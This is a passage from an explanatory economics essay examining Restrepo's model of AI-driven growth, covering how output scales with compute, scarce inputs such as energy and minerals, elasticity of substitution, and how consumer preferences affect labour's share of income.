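where H is the compute needed to replace all human work. In the two-task economy H is 400, and labour's share is exactly 400/(Q + 400) once computers do both tasks. Total wages stay at 100 while output grows.

Restrepo uses estimates that the human brain performs between 10^15 and 10^18 operations per second. For 8 billion people, H would be between about 10^25 and 10^28. Today's capacity is 10^21, so compute would have to grow at least several thousand times before this formula limited labour's share to a half. He expects compute to grow much more than that, citing an estimate that capacity could eventually reach 10^54. The brain estimates are only a rough guide to H, because an AI system may need more or less compute than a brain to do the same job.

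### Does twice the compute do twice the work?

For output to be proportional to compute, F must have constant returns and compute must not have diminishing returns within each task. Restrepo's formula for X(ω) meets the second condition, because 10 times as much compute always does 10 times as much work. If the work done by computers rose only in proportion to compute to the power 0.9, output would eventually do the same, even with constant returns in F. Doubling compute would then raise output by 87%.

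The main argument for the formula is that software is easy to copy. If one AI system can process 100 insurance claims a day on one chip, two copies on two chips can process 200. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which models the automation of AI research, defines efficiency as the amount of work one unit of compute does on a task AI can perform, and capability as the share of tasks AI can perform at all. More compute lets a company run more copies, while better AI technology improves the efficiency and capability of those copies.

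Thompson and colleagues point out that the returns to compute diminish strongly as AI systems get larger. Their example is ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles whose rules the solver must work out. When they wrote in 2025, the best AI score was 16%, against a human average of 62%, even though the cost per puzzle had risen more than a thousandfold. They warn that matching people on tasks like this could take many more orders of magnitude of compute.

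The score is now out of date. The winning entry in the annual ARC Prize competition scored 24% in 2025, at $0.20 per puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). In December 2026 the winner scored 91.25%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). This did not take an enormous amount of compute. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard using four graphics chips for twelve hours, and attributes the result to many complementary improvements in design and training. In Restrepo's terms, better methods greatly reduced c(ω) for this task.

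The general point about diminishing returns has held up better than the example. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that a model's score typically levels off as it gets more time to think. But this concerns how well a system does one task, while Restrepo's formula concerns how many tasks it completes at a human standard. Diminishing returns can make c(ω) very high and delay AGI, but once a system is good enough, a second copy can do as much as the first.

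The formula therefore seems reasonable for work that consists of many separate jobs, such as processing insurance claims. It is less convincing for a single difficult problem, where a hundred copies may all try the same ideas. Output can also grow faster than compute, because a company has to train a model before it can run any copies. Suppose training takes 100 units of compute. A company with 200 units has 100 left for running copies, and a company with 400 has 300, so doubling total compute triples the work done, which means returns are increasing. Restrepo's model doesn't include training compute.

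### What if physical work needs far more compute?

Moravec's paradox is the observation that tasks people find easy, such as walking and grasping objects, can be harder for computers than mathematics or logic. In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, Marc Bara uses this paradox to argue that labour may keep a large share of income. He divides work into cognitive and physical tasks and assumes that physical tasks need far more compute, with some bottlenecks needing an infinite amount.

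If people must do all the physical work and the production function is Cobb-Douglas with an exponent of 0.5 on that work, workers keep half of all income. Output then grows only half as fast as compute, unless the number of workers or their productivity also grows.

Restrepo already allows the compute a task needs, c(ω), to differ between tasks by any amount, although Bara presents such differences as a departure from an assumption that all tasks need the same amount. The long-run result changes only if some tasks need infinite compute or total compute is limited. In Bara's own numerical example, every task needs a finite amount, and labour's share still falls towards zero.

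This example uses the two-task economy with a much larger gap between the compute needed for each task. Replacing an hour of human work takes 10^14 operations for cognitive tasks and 10^21 for physical ones. Compute starts at 10^22 operations a year and grows by 22% a year, and people supply 10^9 hours of labour.

- After 11.5 years, computers can do all the cognitive work, and labour's share is 50%.
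- For the next 80 years, people do the physical work and keep half of the income.
- After 92 years, computers begin to do physical work as well.

With costs of 1 and 4 and the same growth in compute, the middle period would last only seven years.

Bara's table puts labour's share at zero by year 100, but this is too early. Restrepo's formula gives about 17% in that year, and the share doesn't fall below 1% until about year 115.

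The starting values also need correcting. Bara cites an estimate of 10^22 operations per second but uses it as the figure for a whole year, which understates compute about 30-million-fold. His 10^9 hours of labour correspond to only 500,000 full-time workers. With the right unit for compute and 3.5 billion workers, computers would begin to do physical work after about 50 years instead of 92. They would also have had enough compute for all cognitive work in 2025, which suggests that cognitive work needs more compute than he assumes or that AI still lacked some of the necessary abilities. The dates are therefore of little use, but the example shows that a large gap in compute requirements can preserve labour's share for decades.

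Non-physical work may also be a bottleneck that only people can handle. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the real limit on growth is the cost of having people verify what AI systems do. In this view, adding AI workers without more human oversight produces work that looks valuable but damages the economy. Verification would then be a bottleneck task that no amount of compute could do, contrary to Restrepo's AGI premise. If AI systems can learn to verify each other's work reliably, a finite amount of compute would be enough and his results would apply again.

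### Can energy and compute be a single input?

Physical work also needs machines and energy. Restrepo assumes that computers can control the machines. He treats Q as a bundle of energy and computing, which works if every task uses the two in the same proportion. Then c(ω) is a number of bundles, and all the proofs still hold.

In practice, different tasks use computing and energy in different proportions. Suppose there are no workers, each unit of office work takes 1 unit of computing and 1 unit of energy, and each unit of manual work takes 1 unit of computing and 9 units of energy. Output is again √(X1 × X2). An economy with 200 units of computing and 1,000 units of energy can do 100 units of each task, so its output is 100.

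| Computing | Energy | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 400 | 2,000 | 200 |
| 400 | 1,000 | 156 |
| Unlimited | 1,000 | 167 |

Doubling both computing and energy doubles output, but doubling computing alone raises it by 56%. Without more energy, output cannot exceed 167, however much computing is added. Proposition 3 therefore applies to the bundle only if energy supply grows in proportion to computing.

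## What changes when one input cannot be made with compute?

In the energy example, extra computing could not raise output above 167 unless the energy supply grew too. With other inputs that compute can't produce, output may stop rising, rise more slowly than compute, or keep rising in proportion to it, depending on how well compute can substitute for them.

### The step that fails

Restrepo treats labour and compute as a single pool, R. If a pool of 1 can produce A, a pool of R can do R times as much of every task and produce A × R. This step fails if production also needs a scarce input, M, because the economy can't multiply M by R as well.

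Suppose output has constant returns over the pool and M together, and write it as F(R, M). Moving R outside gives

F(R, M) = R × F(1, M/R).

F(1, M/R) replaces the constant A. It is the output of a pool of 1 with M/R units of the scarce input. As R grows, M/R shrinks towards zero, so output per unit of the pool falls towards F(1, 0), the output with none of the scarce input.

If F(1, 0) is positive, M is not essential, and output eventually becomes proportional to compute, as in Restrepo's model. If F(1, 0) is zero, M is essential, and output per unit of compute falls toward zero as compute grows.

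Like labour in the earlier CES example, M can be a bottleneck in Restrepo's sense without being essential. With σ = 2 and a weight of 0.05 on M, F(1, 0) is 0.95², or about 0.90, so extra compute keeps adding output at a nearly constant rate.

### How far output can rise

In the running example, M has a weight, m, of 0.05 and the pool is simply Q + L. The arithmetic is easier if the pool, M and output are all measured relative to their starting levels, so that each starts at 1. The CES formula for output is

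Y = [(1 − m) × R^ρ + m × M^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

In the table, labour and compute together grow from 1 to 1,000 while M stays at 1.

| σ | Output | Ceiling on output | M's final share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.6 | 3.6 | Almost 100% |
| 0.5 | 19.6 | 20 | 98% |
| 0.75 | 328 | 8,000 | 34% |
| 0.9 | 603 | 512 billion | 10% |
| 1 | 708 | None | 5% |
| 2 | 906 | None | 0.2% |

The ceiling comes from the formula for output. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so R^ρ gets smaller as R grows and eventually vanishes. With M equal to 1, the remaining term is

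m^(1/ρ) = m^(σ/(σ − 1)).

At σ = 0.5 the exponent is −1, and the ceiling is 1/0.05, or 20. At σ = 0.75 the exponent is −3, and the ceiling is 20³, or 8,000.

M's share of income can also be used to estimate how much more growth extra compute will bring. Under constant returns and competitive pay, output grows at the average of the growth rates of the pool and of M, weighted by their income shares. Once M earns 98% of income, growth in the pool contributes almost nothing. At σ = 0.5, doubling the pool again from 1,000 to 2,000 would raise output by about 1%.

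### Could compute replace the scarce input?

Thompson and colleagues express the essential-input condition in words, writing that AI must replace materials, space and energy as well as labour. Even a very inefficient replacement is enough. Suppose σ is 0.5, but 1,000 units of compute can do the job of one unit of M, perhaps by running machines that recycle waste. M is then like another task on Restrepo's list, one that takes 1,000 units of compute per unit.

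At first it isn't worth using compute this way. It becomes worthwhile when the pool reaches about 138 times its starting size, and from then on output is

Y = (R + 1,000)/64.7.

A pool of 1,000 units of compute now produces 31 units of output instead of 19.6, and a pool of one million produces about 15,500 instead of 20. Output is linear in compute again, but each extra unit of compute adds only 0.015 units of output, down from 0.95 at the start. Needing a lot of compute to replace M therefore makes the economy much poorer than it would otherwise be, but doesn't stop it growing.

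The condition can't hold literally for energy, because computers need energy to run. It may hold for a particular metal if other materials can do the same job. If nothing can replace an input, Restrepo's result requires its supply to grow as fast as compute.

### How does this compare with a task only people can do?

A task that AI never learns to do can limit growth in the same way as a scarce input. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, study an economy in which tasks are complements, so a shortage of any one task, which they call a weak link, holds back total output.

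They ask how much richer the economy would become if machines did some tasks with infinite productivity and nothing else changed. If spending on those tasks is initially a share s of GDP, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

This is the ceiling formula from the running example, with 1 − s in place of m. Software accounts for about 2% of GDP, so with σ = 0.5 an unlimited supply of it would raise output by only 2%. If cognitive work accounts for a third of GDP, unlimited cognitive work would raise output by 50%.

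Jones and Tonetti also consider the case in which machines eventually do 95% of tasks with infinite productivity, but people must always do the other 5%. Output then rises by a factor of 20^(σ/(1 − σ)), which is 3.6 with their preferred σ of 0.3, as in the first row of the table. Afterwards, output per worker grows only as fast as people get better at the remaining tasks, which they assume is 0.5% a year.

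(They use the word "essential" more narrowly, only for inputs that impose a ceiling, so at σ = 1 they count no input as essential.)

One difference between a scarce input and a task that only people can do is who receives the income. In Jones and Tonetti's model, labour's share of income rises towards 100% if people must always do some of the tasks. If the scarce input M limits output instead, its owners receive this income.

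The other difference is that better AI can eliminate the human task. Restrepo's AGI premise is that it eventually will. In Jones and Tonetti's model, output becomes proportional to capital once machines can do every task, and growth then accelerates without limit. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, income in the model becomes infinite around 2060. But the model has no land or minerals. If production also needed a fixed amount of M, with σ below 1, a weak link would remain after the last human task was automated, unless technology also made M more productive.

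### Why today's income share can't settle the question

Every row of the table starts with M earning 5% of income, but the ceiling ranges from 3.6 to 512 billion, or doesn't exist, because it depends on σ, which can't be inferred from the starting share.

An input that earns no income can still limit output. Suppose M is fixed at 1 and output is the smaller of the pool, R, and 20 × M. While the pool is below 20, there is more M than anyone can use, so it is free. Once the pool passes 20, extra compute adds nothing to output and the owners of M receive all the income. Sunlight and desert land are cheap today partly because people use so little of the supply.

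Changes in the share are more informative. If σ were 0.5 and M stayed fixed, doubling the pool would raise M's share from 5% to 9.5%. Trammell and Korinek doubt that a hard limit will bind soon, partly because the share of natural resources is not appreciably rising. They add that rare earths are widespread in the Earth's crust at low concentrations, so miners with enough energy could extract more.

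A flat share is weaker evidence against a low σ than it would be if the supply of resources had stayed fixed while the economy grew. People have opened new mines and learned to use materials more efficiently. If the effective supply of resources grew as fast as everything else, their share would have stayed flat whatever the value of σ. The evidence is therefore more reassuring about a future in which supply keeps up than about one in which compute grows 1,000-fold and the supply of some material doesn't.

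Trammell and Korinek think it would be optimistic to assume that resources do not slow growth, so they concentrate on the Cobb-Douglas case.

Most of the available estimates of σ concern other inputs. An earlier draft by Jones and Tonetti cites studies that put the elasticity between capital and labour at roughly 0.4 to 0.7. It also reports that computers' share of income in American business fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computing power grew enormously, as we would expect if computing and the other inputs are complements. But most of those other inputs are people and ordinary machines, so we can learn little from these figures about how well compute could replace copper or land.

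The value of σ for scarce inputs matters less in short-term forecasts. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) model the American economy up to 2030. They assume constant returns, weight tasks by current spending shares, and set σ between tasks to 0.5, but note that estimates range from below 1 to above it. In their most extreme scenario, AI makes GDP in 2030 32% higher than it would otherwise be. If the pool in the running example grew by 32%, output would rise by 30.2% with σ = 1 and 29.9% with σ = 0.5.

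In simulations calibrated to the American private business sector, Jones and Tonetti compare an economy that eventually automates every task with one that never automates 3% of them. The two economies' paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years, but growth eventually explodes in the first and slows to a very low rate in the second.

### When output has to pay for compute

So far compute has grown for reasons outside the model, as it does in Restrepo's. In the Cobb-Douglas case, once labour is a negligible part of the pool, output then grows at the rate

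g_Y = (1 − m) × g_Q + m × g_M,

where g_Q and g_M are the growth rates of compute and the scarce input. If compute grows by 30% a year and M is fixed, output grows by 28.5%. The scarce input makes very little difference to growth, and this remains true however large the economy becomes.

But someone has to pay for the compute. Thompson and colleagues urge economists to build models that explain how much compute an economy produces, and a scarce input can have a much larger effect in these models.

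Suppose that machines and compute can do all work, that no input is scarce, and that each unit of capital produces q units of output a year. If people invest a share s of output and a fraction δ of capital wears out each year, capital and output both grow at s × q − δ. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving uses this formula in a 2026 technical note on catch-up growth. If q is 0.5, s is 56% and δ is 10%, growth is 18% a year. It never slows down, because twice as much capital always produces twice as much output to invest.

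Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, get the same 18% from their own model of full automation, in which people choose how much to save. They then add a fixed factor, M, which stands for minerals or matter. Everything that the economy can build, including compute, robots, power plants and factories, belongs to capital, K. Once a machine can stand in for a worker at the margin, output is

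Y = A × (K + L)^(1−m) × M^m.

The marginal product of capital is now

(1 − m) × A × [M/(K + L)]^m,

which falls towards zero as capital grows. In Korinek and Suh's standard calibration, investors need to earn 10% a year to cover depreciation and another 4% to make waiting worthwhile. They stop adding to the capital stock when the marginal product falls to 14%. Solving for the capital stock at that point, K*, gives

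K* + L = M × [(1 − m) × A/0.14]^(1/m).

After that, investment only replaces capital that wears out, and without better technology output stays constant.

The exponent 1/m makes this limit extremely sensitive to m, the weight of the scarce input. With A = 0.5, as in the paper's calibration, growth stops at 190 units of capital and labour per unit of M if m is 0.2, at 118,000 if m is 0.1, and at 41 billion if m is 0.05. The table applies the same calibration to the running example, with m at 0.05 and the pool and M both starting at 1.

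| σ | If compute grows for outside reasons | If output has to pay for compute and other capital |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Output approaches 20 times its starting level | Growth stops when output has risen 9.7-fold |
| 1 | Output grows 95% as fast as compute | Growth stops when capital has risen about 41-billion-fold |
| 2 | Output eventually grows as fast as compute | Growth settles at about 15.6% a year |
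| M plays no part | Output grows as fast as compute | Growth is 18% a year |

With σ = 0.5, growth stops at about half the ceiling, because the returns on extra capital become too low to justify more investment. With σ = 1, the end of growth is so distant that the slowdown before it matters more. If people kept investing 56% of output, capital growth would fall from 18% a year initially to 10% once capital had grown 1,000-fold and 4% once it had grown a million-fold. A scarce input with a weight of 5% can therefore eventually reduce growth by far more than 5%.

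Korinek and Suh also show that a fixed factor matters while some tasks still need people. In their model, labour stops being scarce once the share of tasks that machines can do reaches K/(K + L), which is 80% if there are four machines per worker. Without M, capital can grow fast enough to keep this threshold above the automated share forever. With M, capital never exceeds K*, so the threshold never exceeds K*/(K* + L), and the automated share must eventually reach it if that share approaches 100%.

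In a simulation of this with m = 0.10 and a constant fraction of the remaining tasks automated each year, wages peak after about 10 years. After 25 years, an extra worker adds no more to output than an extra machine.

These dates depend on both M's weight and how scarce M is at the start. With one unit of M per worker and their standard calibration, K* would be about 118,000 machines per worker. If machines took over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, as in their business-as-usual scenario, labour would stay scarce for centuries. Their simulated economy must therefore begin with much less M or less productive technology. The simulation illustrates the mechanism but is not a forecast.

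Better technology can keep growth going. Trammell and Korinek derive the long-run growth rate when A improves by g_A a year and M is fixed. Capital eventually grows as fast as output, so g_Y = g_A + (1 − m) × g_Y, which gives

g_Y = g_A/m.

With m at 0.05, improvements of 1% a year produce growth of 20% a year. In an economy where people do most of the work and capital has a weight of a third, the same improvements produce only 1.5%. In this model, a small fixed factor prevents growth from accelerating forever but still allows very fast growth.

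### Scarce inputs in the making of compute

A scarce input may limit the supply of compute rather than what the economy can do with it. Korinek and Suh expect chips and chip factories to be bottlenecks in the short term, but count both as capital because the economy can build more of them. They treat the raw materials in chips, such as some rare earths, as fixed.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how an automated industrial economy could expand itself. Robots would extract materials and build factories, power plants and chips, and the chips would be used to train AI to control more robots. According to the paper, nothing would constrain this feedback loop until natural resources became scarce.

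*Long Run Policy Analysis and Long Run Growth* (Rebelo, 1990) makes the condition more precise. It shows that an economy with constant returns can keep growing without outside improvements in technology, but needs a "core" of capital goods that it can produce without land or any other input it can't accumulate. This applies to the whole supply chain, so a chip factory that uses no copper itself still fails the condition if its machines can't be made without copper. This is the essential-input test applied to capital goods instead of final output.

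The effect of a scarce input depends heavily on where it is needed. Suppose a fixed fraction of compute is used to build more compute. At the start, this adds 50% to the stock each year, while 10% wears out.

- **M is needed only for final goods.** Compute grows by 40% a year forever. With σ = 1, output eventually grows by 38% a year. With σ = 0.5, compute still grows without limit, but output can't rise more than 20-fold.
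- **M is needed only for making compute.** With σ = 0.5, each unit of compute adds less and less new compute as M becomes scarcer. The stock stops growing at 81 times its starting level, when the additions only just replace what wears out. Output can't rise more than 81-fold either.

Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which human labour is the fixed input and limits the production of final goods. Machines can build more machines without people, but making consumer goods requires both machines and people, combined in a Cobb-Douglas function. Capital and consumption both grow exponentially, but consumption grows at a lower rate.

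If the scarce input M is needed only to make compute, Restrepo's production function can be exactly right. Doubling labour and compute would double output, and a study of how companies use compute would find constant returns. But his other premise, that compute grows without bound, would fail. Scarce materials can therefore matter even if production has constant returns to labour and compute.

A limit on compute could also prevent full automation. In the two-task economy from the previous section, computers start doing manual work only when there are more than 400 units of compute. If a shortage of some material limits compute to 300 units, people will always do all the manual work and keep half of all income, even though AI could do every task with a finite amount of compute.

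*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* states a general version of this result: people keep doing part of a physical bottleneck task if replacing them would take more compute than the economy can ever have. The proof has a gap, because it considers a path on which output grows without limit, which is impossible when labour and compute are both limited. But the conclusion does hold in the two-task economy, where replacing the 100 people doing manual work would take 400 units of compute and the economy has only 300.

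## Do the other standard assumptions hold without balanced growth?

Besides constant returns, Restrepo assumes the production function F is increasing, concave and differentiable. Textbook growth models usually add the Inada conditions, which describe what happens when an input becomes extremely scarce or plentiful. Economists rarely had to worry about these assumptions while growth was roughly balanced, but Restrepo's economy has no balanced growth path, so Thompson and colleagues question them.

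Most of these assumptions can fail without changing Restrepo's long-run result, as long as compute can do every task. The result is more sensitive to what people want to buy as they grow richer.

### Why balanced growth supports the usual production functions

Kaldor's facts include a third regularity, that capital has grown about as fast as output. Hirofumi Uzawa worked out in 1961 what this pattern implies about technology.

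Suppose 100 workers and 300 units of capital produce 100 units of output a year. The number of workers stays the same, while capital and output both grow by 2% a year. After 35 years, both have doubled, to 600 units of capital and 200 units of output. Under constant returns, the original technology could also have produced 200 units of output, using 600 units of capital and 200 workers. The new technology has therefore had the same effect as doubling the number of workers.

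Uzawa's theorem generalises this argument. If production has constant returns to capital and labour, and output, capital and consumption all grow at constant rates, then technological progress along that path is equivalent to making each worker more effective.

In both years of the example, there are 3 units of capital per effective worker. Because this ratio never changes, economists only need a production function that works near a ratio of 3, and they can't learn which function would still work at 3,000 even from a century of balanced growth. Balanced growth isn't evidence for constant returns either, since the theorem assumes them.

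It is still surprising that income shares stayed so stable while machines took over so much work. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, the economist Alex Imas calls it remarkable that labour still receives over 60% of income. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, ask whether AI can fit the same pattern.

The Stanford economist Chad Jones suggests in a set of slides how labour's share of income could stay constant as automation spreads. If tasks are complements, automating more of them raises capital's share, but better machines lower it by reducing the price of the work they do, and the two effects can cancel out. With an elasticity of 0.5 between tasks, machines could go from doing half of all tasks to doing 90% without changing labour's share, provided that effective capital per worker rose 81-fold. Going from half to 99% would require a 9,801-fold rise. At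 100%, no human task remains whose value could rise, so better machines can no longer maintain labour's share.

Restrepo's economy can still grow at a nearly constant rate. This happens in the running example without a scarce input, where output is Q + L, if compute grows by 20% a year from 80 while labour stays at 20.

| Year | Growth of output over the next year | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|
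| 0 | 16.0% | 20% |
| 10 | 19.2% | 3.9% |
| 20 | 19.9% | 0.6% |

Growth settles at 20%, but it isn't balanced, because labour's share keeps falling towards zero.

Constant returns describes how output changes when all inputs grow in the same proportion, but here compute grows far more than labour. Restrepo's result still holds because compute can do every task. If land or ore also matter, however, the outcome depends on how F behaves at input ratios that no economy has ever come close to.

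### Congestion, indivisible projects and fixed proportions

A production function is increasing if adding more of an input never reduces output. Congestion can violate this assumption. Suppose that n delivery trucks share a road network, and each makes 10 − n/100 deliveries a day. With 500 trucks there are 2,500 deliveries a day, but with 800 there are only 1,600. Another company may still add a truck, because it gains about two deliveries a day while the other companies' trucks lose about eight.

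Restrepo considers the allocation that maximises output, which would keep 300 of the 800 trucks off the road. A toll could do the same. Deliveries would then never fall, but they couldn't rise above 2,500. With good management, congestion therefore has the same effect as a scarce input, in this case road space.

A production function is concave if the average of two sets of inputs yields at least the average of their outputs. Large projects violate this when half a project is useless. Suppose a chip factory takes 100 units of resources and produces 100 units of output, but an unfinished factory produces nothing. Then 100 units of resources yield 100 and 200 yield 200, but 150 yield only 100, when concavity requires at least 150.

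The waste caused by a minimum factory size matters less as the economy grows. If each factory needs 100 units of resources, an economy with 150 units wastes a third of them, but one with 100,050 wastes only 0.05%. The wasted share would stay large only if the smallest useful factory grew as fast as the economy. Otherwise, output becomes roughly proportional to resources, although pay is harder to explain. In the economy with 150 units, losing one unit would not reduce output, so a competitive market would price the resources at zero even though together they produce 100.

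Differentiability means output has no kinks, so each input has a well-defined marginal product. It fails when tasks must come in fixed proportions. Suppose output in the two-task economy is the smaller of office work and manual work. When the two are equal, one more unit of office work adds nothing, but one unit less reduces output by one. Any wage for office work between zero and one unit of output is then consistent with competition.

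Compute removes this ambiguity once it does both tasks. One unit of output takes 1 unit of compute for office work and 4 for manual work. With 100 people doing manual work, output is

Y = Q/5 + 80.

A manual worker saves 4 units of compute, each worth 0.2, so the wage is 0.8. F still has a kink, but output is linear in compute and pay is well defined.

Fixed proportions limit growth more when one task can't be automated. Coey (2025) gives the example of an economy that consumes housing and computer code in equal amounts. If 100 workers can each produce one unit of either, the economy starts with 50 of each. As coding becomes more productive, workers move to housing, and output approaches 100 of each. Output can't more than double, however productive coding becomes, so growth falls to zero.

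### The Inada conditions

The Inada conditions require that, when other inputs are fixed, an input's marginal product rises without limit as the amount of the input approaches zero, and falls to zero as the amount grows without limit. In the Solow model, the second condition prevents an economy from growing forever just by accumulating capital, because new machines eventually add too little output to cover the wear on existing ones.

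The second condition fails in Restrepo's economy because the marginal product of compute settles at a positive number, so more compute alone can keep the economy growing.

Larry Jones and Rodolfo Manuelli described this kind of growth in 1990. They showed that an economy with constant returns and diminishing marginal products can grow forever if the marginal product of capital stays high enough. When output has to pay for capital, it isn't enough for the marginal product to be positive. Consider

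Y = b × K + √(K × L),

where the marginal product of capital falls towards b. In Korinek and Suh's calibration, investors need a marginal product of 14% to keep adding capital. If b is 0.2, they never stop, and growth settles at 3% a year. If b is 0.1, they stop at about 156 units of capital per worker.

Economists could rule out such cases by imposing the Inada conditions, but for a CES function of compute and the scarce input M, that would mean assuming from the start that the elasticity of substitution σ is 1. Cobb-Douglas is the only CES function that satisfies the conditions. If σ is above 1, the marginal product of an input never falls to zero, however abundant the input is. If σ is below 1, the marginal product stays finite even when there is almost none of the input. Paulo Barelli and Samuel de Abreu Pessôa argued in 2003 that, for production functions more generally, the conditions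 force σ towards 1 as an input becomes very scarce or very abundant.

However, an elasticity that approaches 1 doesn't guarantee stable income shares. Suppose that k, compute per worker, is large and that output per worker is k/ln(k). As k grows, the marginal product of compute falls to zero and the elasticity approaches 1. But labour's share is 1/ln(k), which is 14% when k is 1,000 and 7% when k is a million. Labour's share can therefore fall towards zero even if the Inada conditions hold.

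The conditions may also take a very long time to matter. With σ = 1 and a weight of 0.05 on M, the marginal product of compute starts at 0.95. It falls only to 0.67 after labour and compute grow 1,000-fold, and to 0.48 after they grow a million-fold.

### A function in which no task is a bottleneck

Thompson and colleagues' example of an economy without bottlenecks uses a Kimball aggregator, a type of function that Miles Kimball introduced in 1995. It defines output indirectly. Output is the number Y that satisfies

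1 = the sum of G(X(ω)/Y) over all tasks,

where G is an increasing, concave function with G(0) = 0 and G(1) = 1. Doubling the amount of every task and output leaves all the ratios unchanged, so the function has constant returns. The important assumption is that the slope of G at zero is finite.

For example, let G(x) = 2x/(1 + x), which has a slope of 2 at zero. With two tasks, the definition simplifies to

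Y² − (X1 + X2) × Y − 3 × X1 × X2 = 0.

Suppose AI does the first task and 100 people do the second, which AI can never do.

| AI's task (X1) | People's task (X2) | Output (Y) | Marginal product of people's task | People's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 300 | 1.5 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1,326 | 2.8 | 21% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10,389 | 3.8 | 4% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 100,399 | 4.0 | 0.4% |

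The marginal product of people's work rises as AI's output grows but never exceeds 4, so total output approaches X1 + 400 and grows as fast as AI's task does. In a CES function with σ = 2 and equal weights, the marginal product of people's task would rise 16-fold over the same range and then keep rising.

The difference arises because G has a finite slope at zero. As people's work becomes a smaller part of the economy, it also becomes easier to replace, and there is a maximum price above which nobody would want more of it. This seems plausible for concerts or handmade furniture. It is hard to believe for farming, because a rich economy could then stop producing food and lose only a fixed amount of output per unit. The example doesn't show which tasks people could do without.

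### How preferences enter the production function

F also reflects what consumers want, and Thompson and colleagues thought constant returns might fail there even if it holds in production. For it to hold there too, preferences must be homothetic, meaning that people with ten times the income, facing the same prices, buy ten times as much of everything. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) explains that economists often assume this for convenience, because it lets them add up different people's purchases into a single measure of consumption.

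Real budgets don't work this way, because a family that has enough to eat will spend most of a pay rise on other things. In 2021, Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri estimated how spending changes with income, using household data from the United States and India and national data from 39 countries. Their model accounts for the decline of agriculture, the rise and fall of manufacturing and the growth of services.

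In a simple version of their demand system, the spending needed to reach a living standard U is

(√(p × U) + U)²,

where p is the price of manufactured goods and services have a price of 1. The two terms in the bracket are proportional to spending on goods and on services. When p and U are both 1, people need to spend 4 and divide it equally between the two. If their income rises 100-fold to 400 and prices don't change, U rises to 16 and services take 80% of spending. If goods also become 100 times cheaper, people can reach the same living standard with only 67 times their original income, and services take 98%.

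Spending can therefore shift because people are richer or because prices have changed. Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, reports that Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri attribute over 75% of the historical shift between sectors to rising incomes.

This is strong evidence against homothetic preferences, but it weakens Restrepo's result less than we might expect. Suppose that compute produces all goods and services, and that a service takes 4 units of compute and a manufactured good takes 1. A service then costs four times as much as a good, regardless of how people divide their spending. Doubling compute doubles every combination of goods and services that the economy can produce, so the value of output at these prices also doubles. As people get richer, the economy produces a different mix of goods and services, but the value of output stays proportional to compute.

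The argument fails if people increasingly want things that compute can't make. Thompson and colleagues say that as people grow richer, they buy more of things like healthcare, entertainment and education. AI could do much of this work, so whether the argument holds depends on how much of the demand is for human contact.

Imas expects a growing "relational sector" in which a human presence is part of what customers pay for. Richer households already spend more of their budgets on eating out, entertainment and education. Starbucks, after trying to automate more of its coffee-making, is now hiring more baristas per shop. In an experiment with art prints, people paid more for a print when it was the only copy, by 44% if it was human-made and 21% if it was AI-generated. These examples show that some people will pay for human work, but not what share of a much larger income they would spend on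 it. On Patel's podcast, Imas says economists lack the data to answer this question.

### Satiation and positional goods

People may also stop wanting more of something altogether. On a podcast from the research institute Epoch AI, Trammell imagines an economy whose only consumer good is the horse. An index with constant returns doubles whenever the number of horses doubles, so it can grow without limit. But living standards have a ceiling, because no number of horses would give people everything that a middle-class American has today.

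Forethought shows how satiation could help workers, using the utility function

u = 10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)),

where K is the amount of machine-made goods and L is the amount of human services, such as concerts. Machine-made goods can provide ten times as much satisfaction in total, but each extra unit soon adds very little. If L stays at 1, labour's share of spending is 9% when K is 1, 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10. Human services become a bottleneck even though people could live quite well without them.

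The distribution of income also starts to matter. When everyone has the same homothetic preferences, moving money from one person to another doesn't change total demand for any good. In Carvalho's (2026) model, innovation happens in mass-market goods, but people can have enough of these, and the rich spend more on exclusive goods and services. Greater inequality therefore reduces the demand for innovation. Carvalho calculates that this explains 40% of the slowdown in American growth between the 1980s and the 2010s. In Restrepo's economy, nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of compute, so effects like this could be much larger.

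Positional goods are goods whose value depends on having more or better ones than other people. If two companies use the same amount of compute for advertising and split the customers equally, doubling both companies' compute will double their spending on it but leave the split unchanged and nobody better off. Forethought calls these contest goods and includes cybersecurity, legal services and weapons.

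The share of income that people spend on a contest depends on how the contest works. If only each side's fraction of total spending matters, doubling the total halves the value of an extra unit of spending, and the share of income stays constant. In court cases, extra spending may soon become useless because the evidence decides the outcome. In wars, the side that spends slightly more may be almost certain to win, so military spending could take an ever larger share. A contest can therefore absorb a lot of compute and keep output growing, while adding little to living standards.

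People may also want work for its own sake. Thompson and colleagues suggest that richer people may look for jobs that let them be creative or keep learning. Full automation would then take away something they value, unless AI could provide an alternative.

### Will people keep spending on what AI automates?

These questions about preferences also affect forecasts for the next few years. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep growing extremely fast, but consider economic growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and regard 4–5% as more reasonable. They point out that an economy growing by 4.7% a year doubles in 15 years, while one growing by 16.6% becomes ten times as large. They have bet that US output per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033.

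Moll and Imas accept that a standard growth model can produce explosive growth, but argue that this requires five assumptions to hold at once:

- Automation is fast and covers the whole economy.
- People continue to spend heavily on what AI automates.
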